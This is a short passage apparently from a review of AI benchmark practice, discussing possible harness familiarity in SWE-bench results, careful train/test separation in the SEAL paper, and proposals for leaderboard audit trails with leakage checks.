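*Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), which describes a model for audio and text, gives results on tau2-bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The paper says that its SWE-bench set-up closely mirrors the training environment and uses the same harness. It presents this as an advantage because the model can apply what it learned more easily. That may well be true, but part of the score could then come from familiarity with the harness.

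*SEAL* (2026) follows the list above more closely. It reports training only on BFCL-v3's training split, which it documents with lists of task identifiers, and it does not use the final test tasks for training or for changing the interface. It also uses BFCL-v4's web search and memory tasks and tau2-bench as tests outside the training distribution, so readers can see whether a gain on BFCL-v3 extends to other tests.

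Coding benchmarks have had similar problems with leaks and faulty grading, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites both. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes leakage checks, audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. HAL already publishes such a second score for tau-bench's airline tasks, based on the 26 tasks without known faults.
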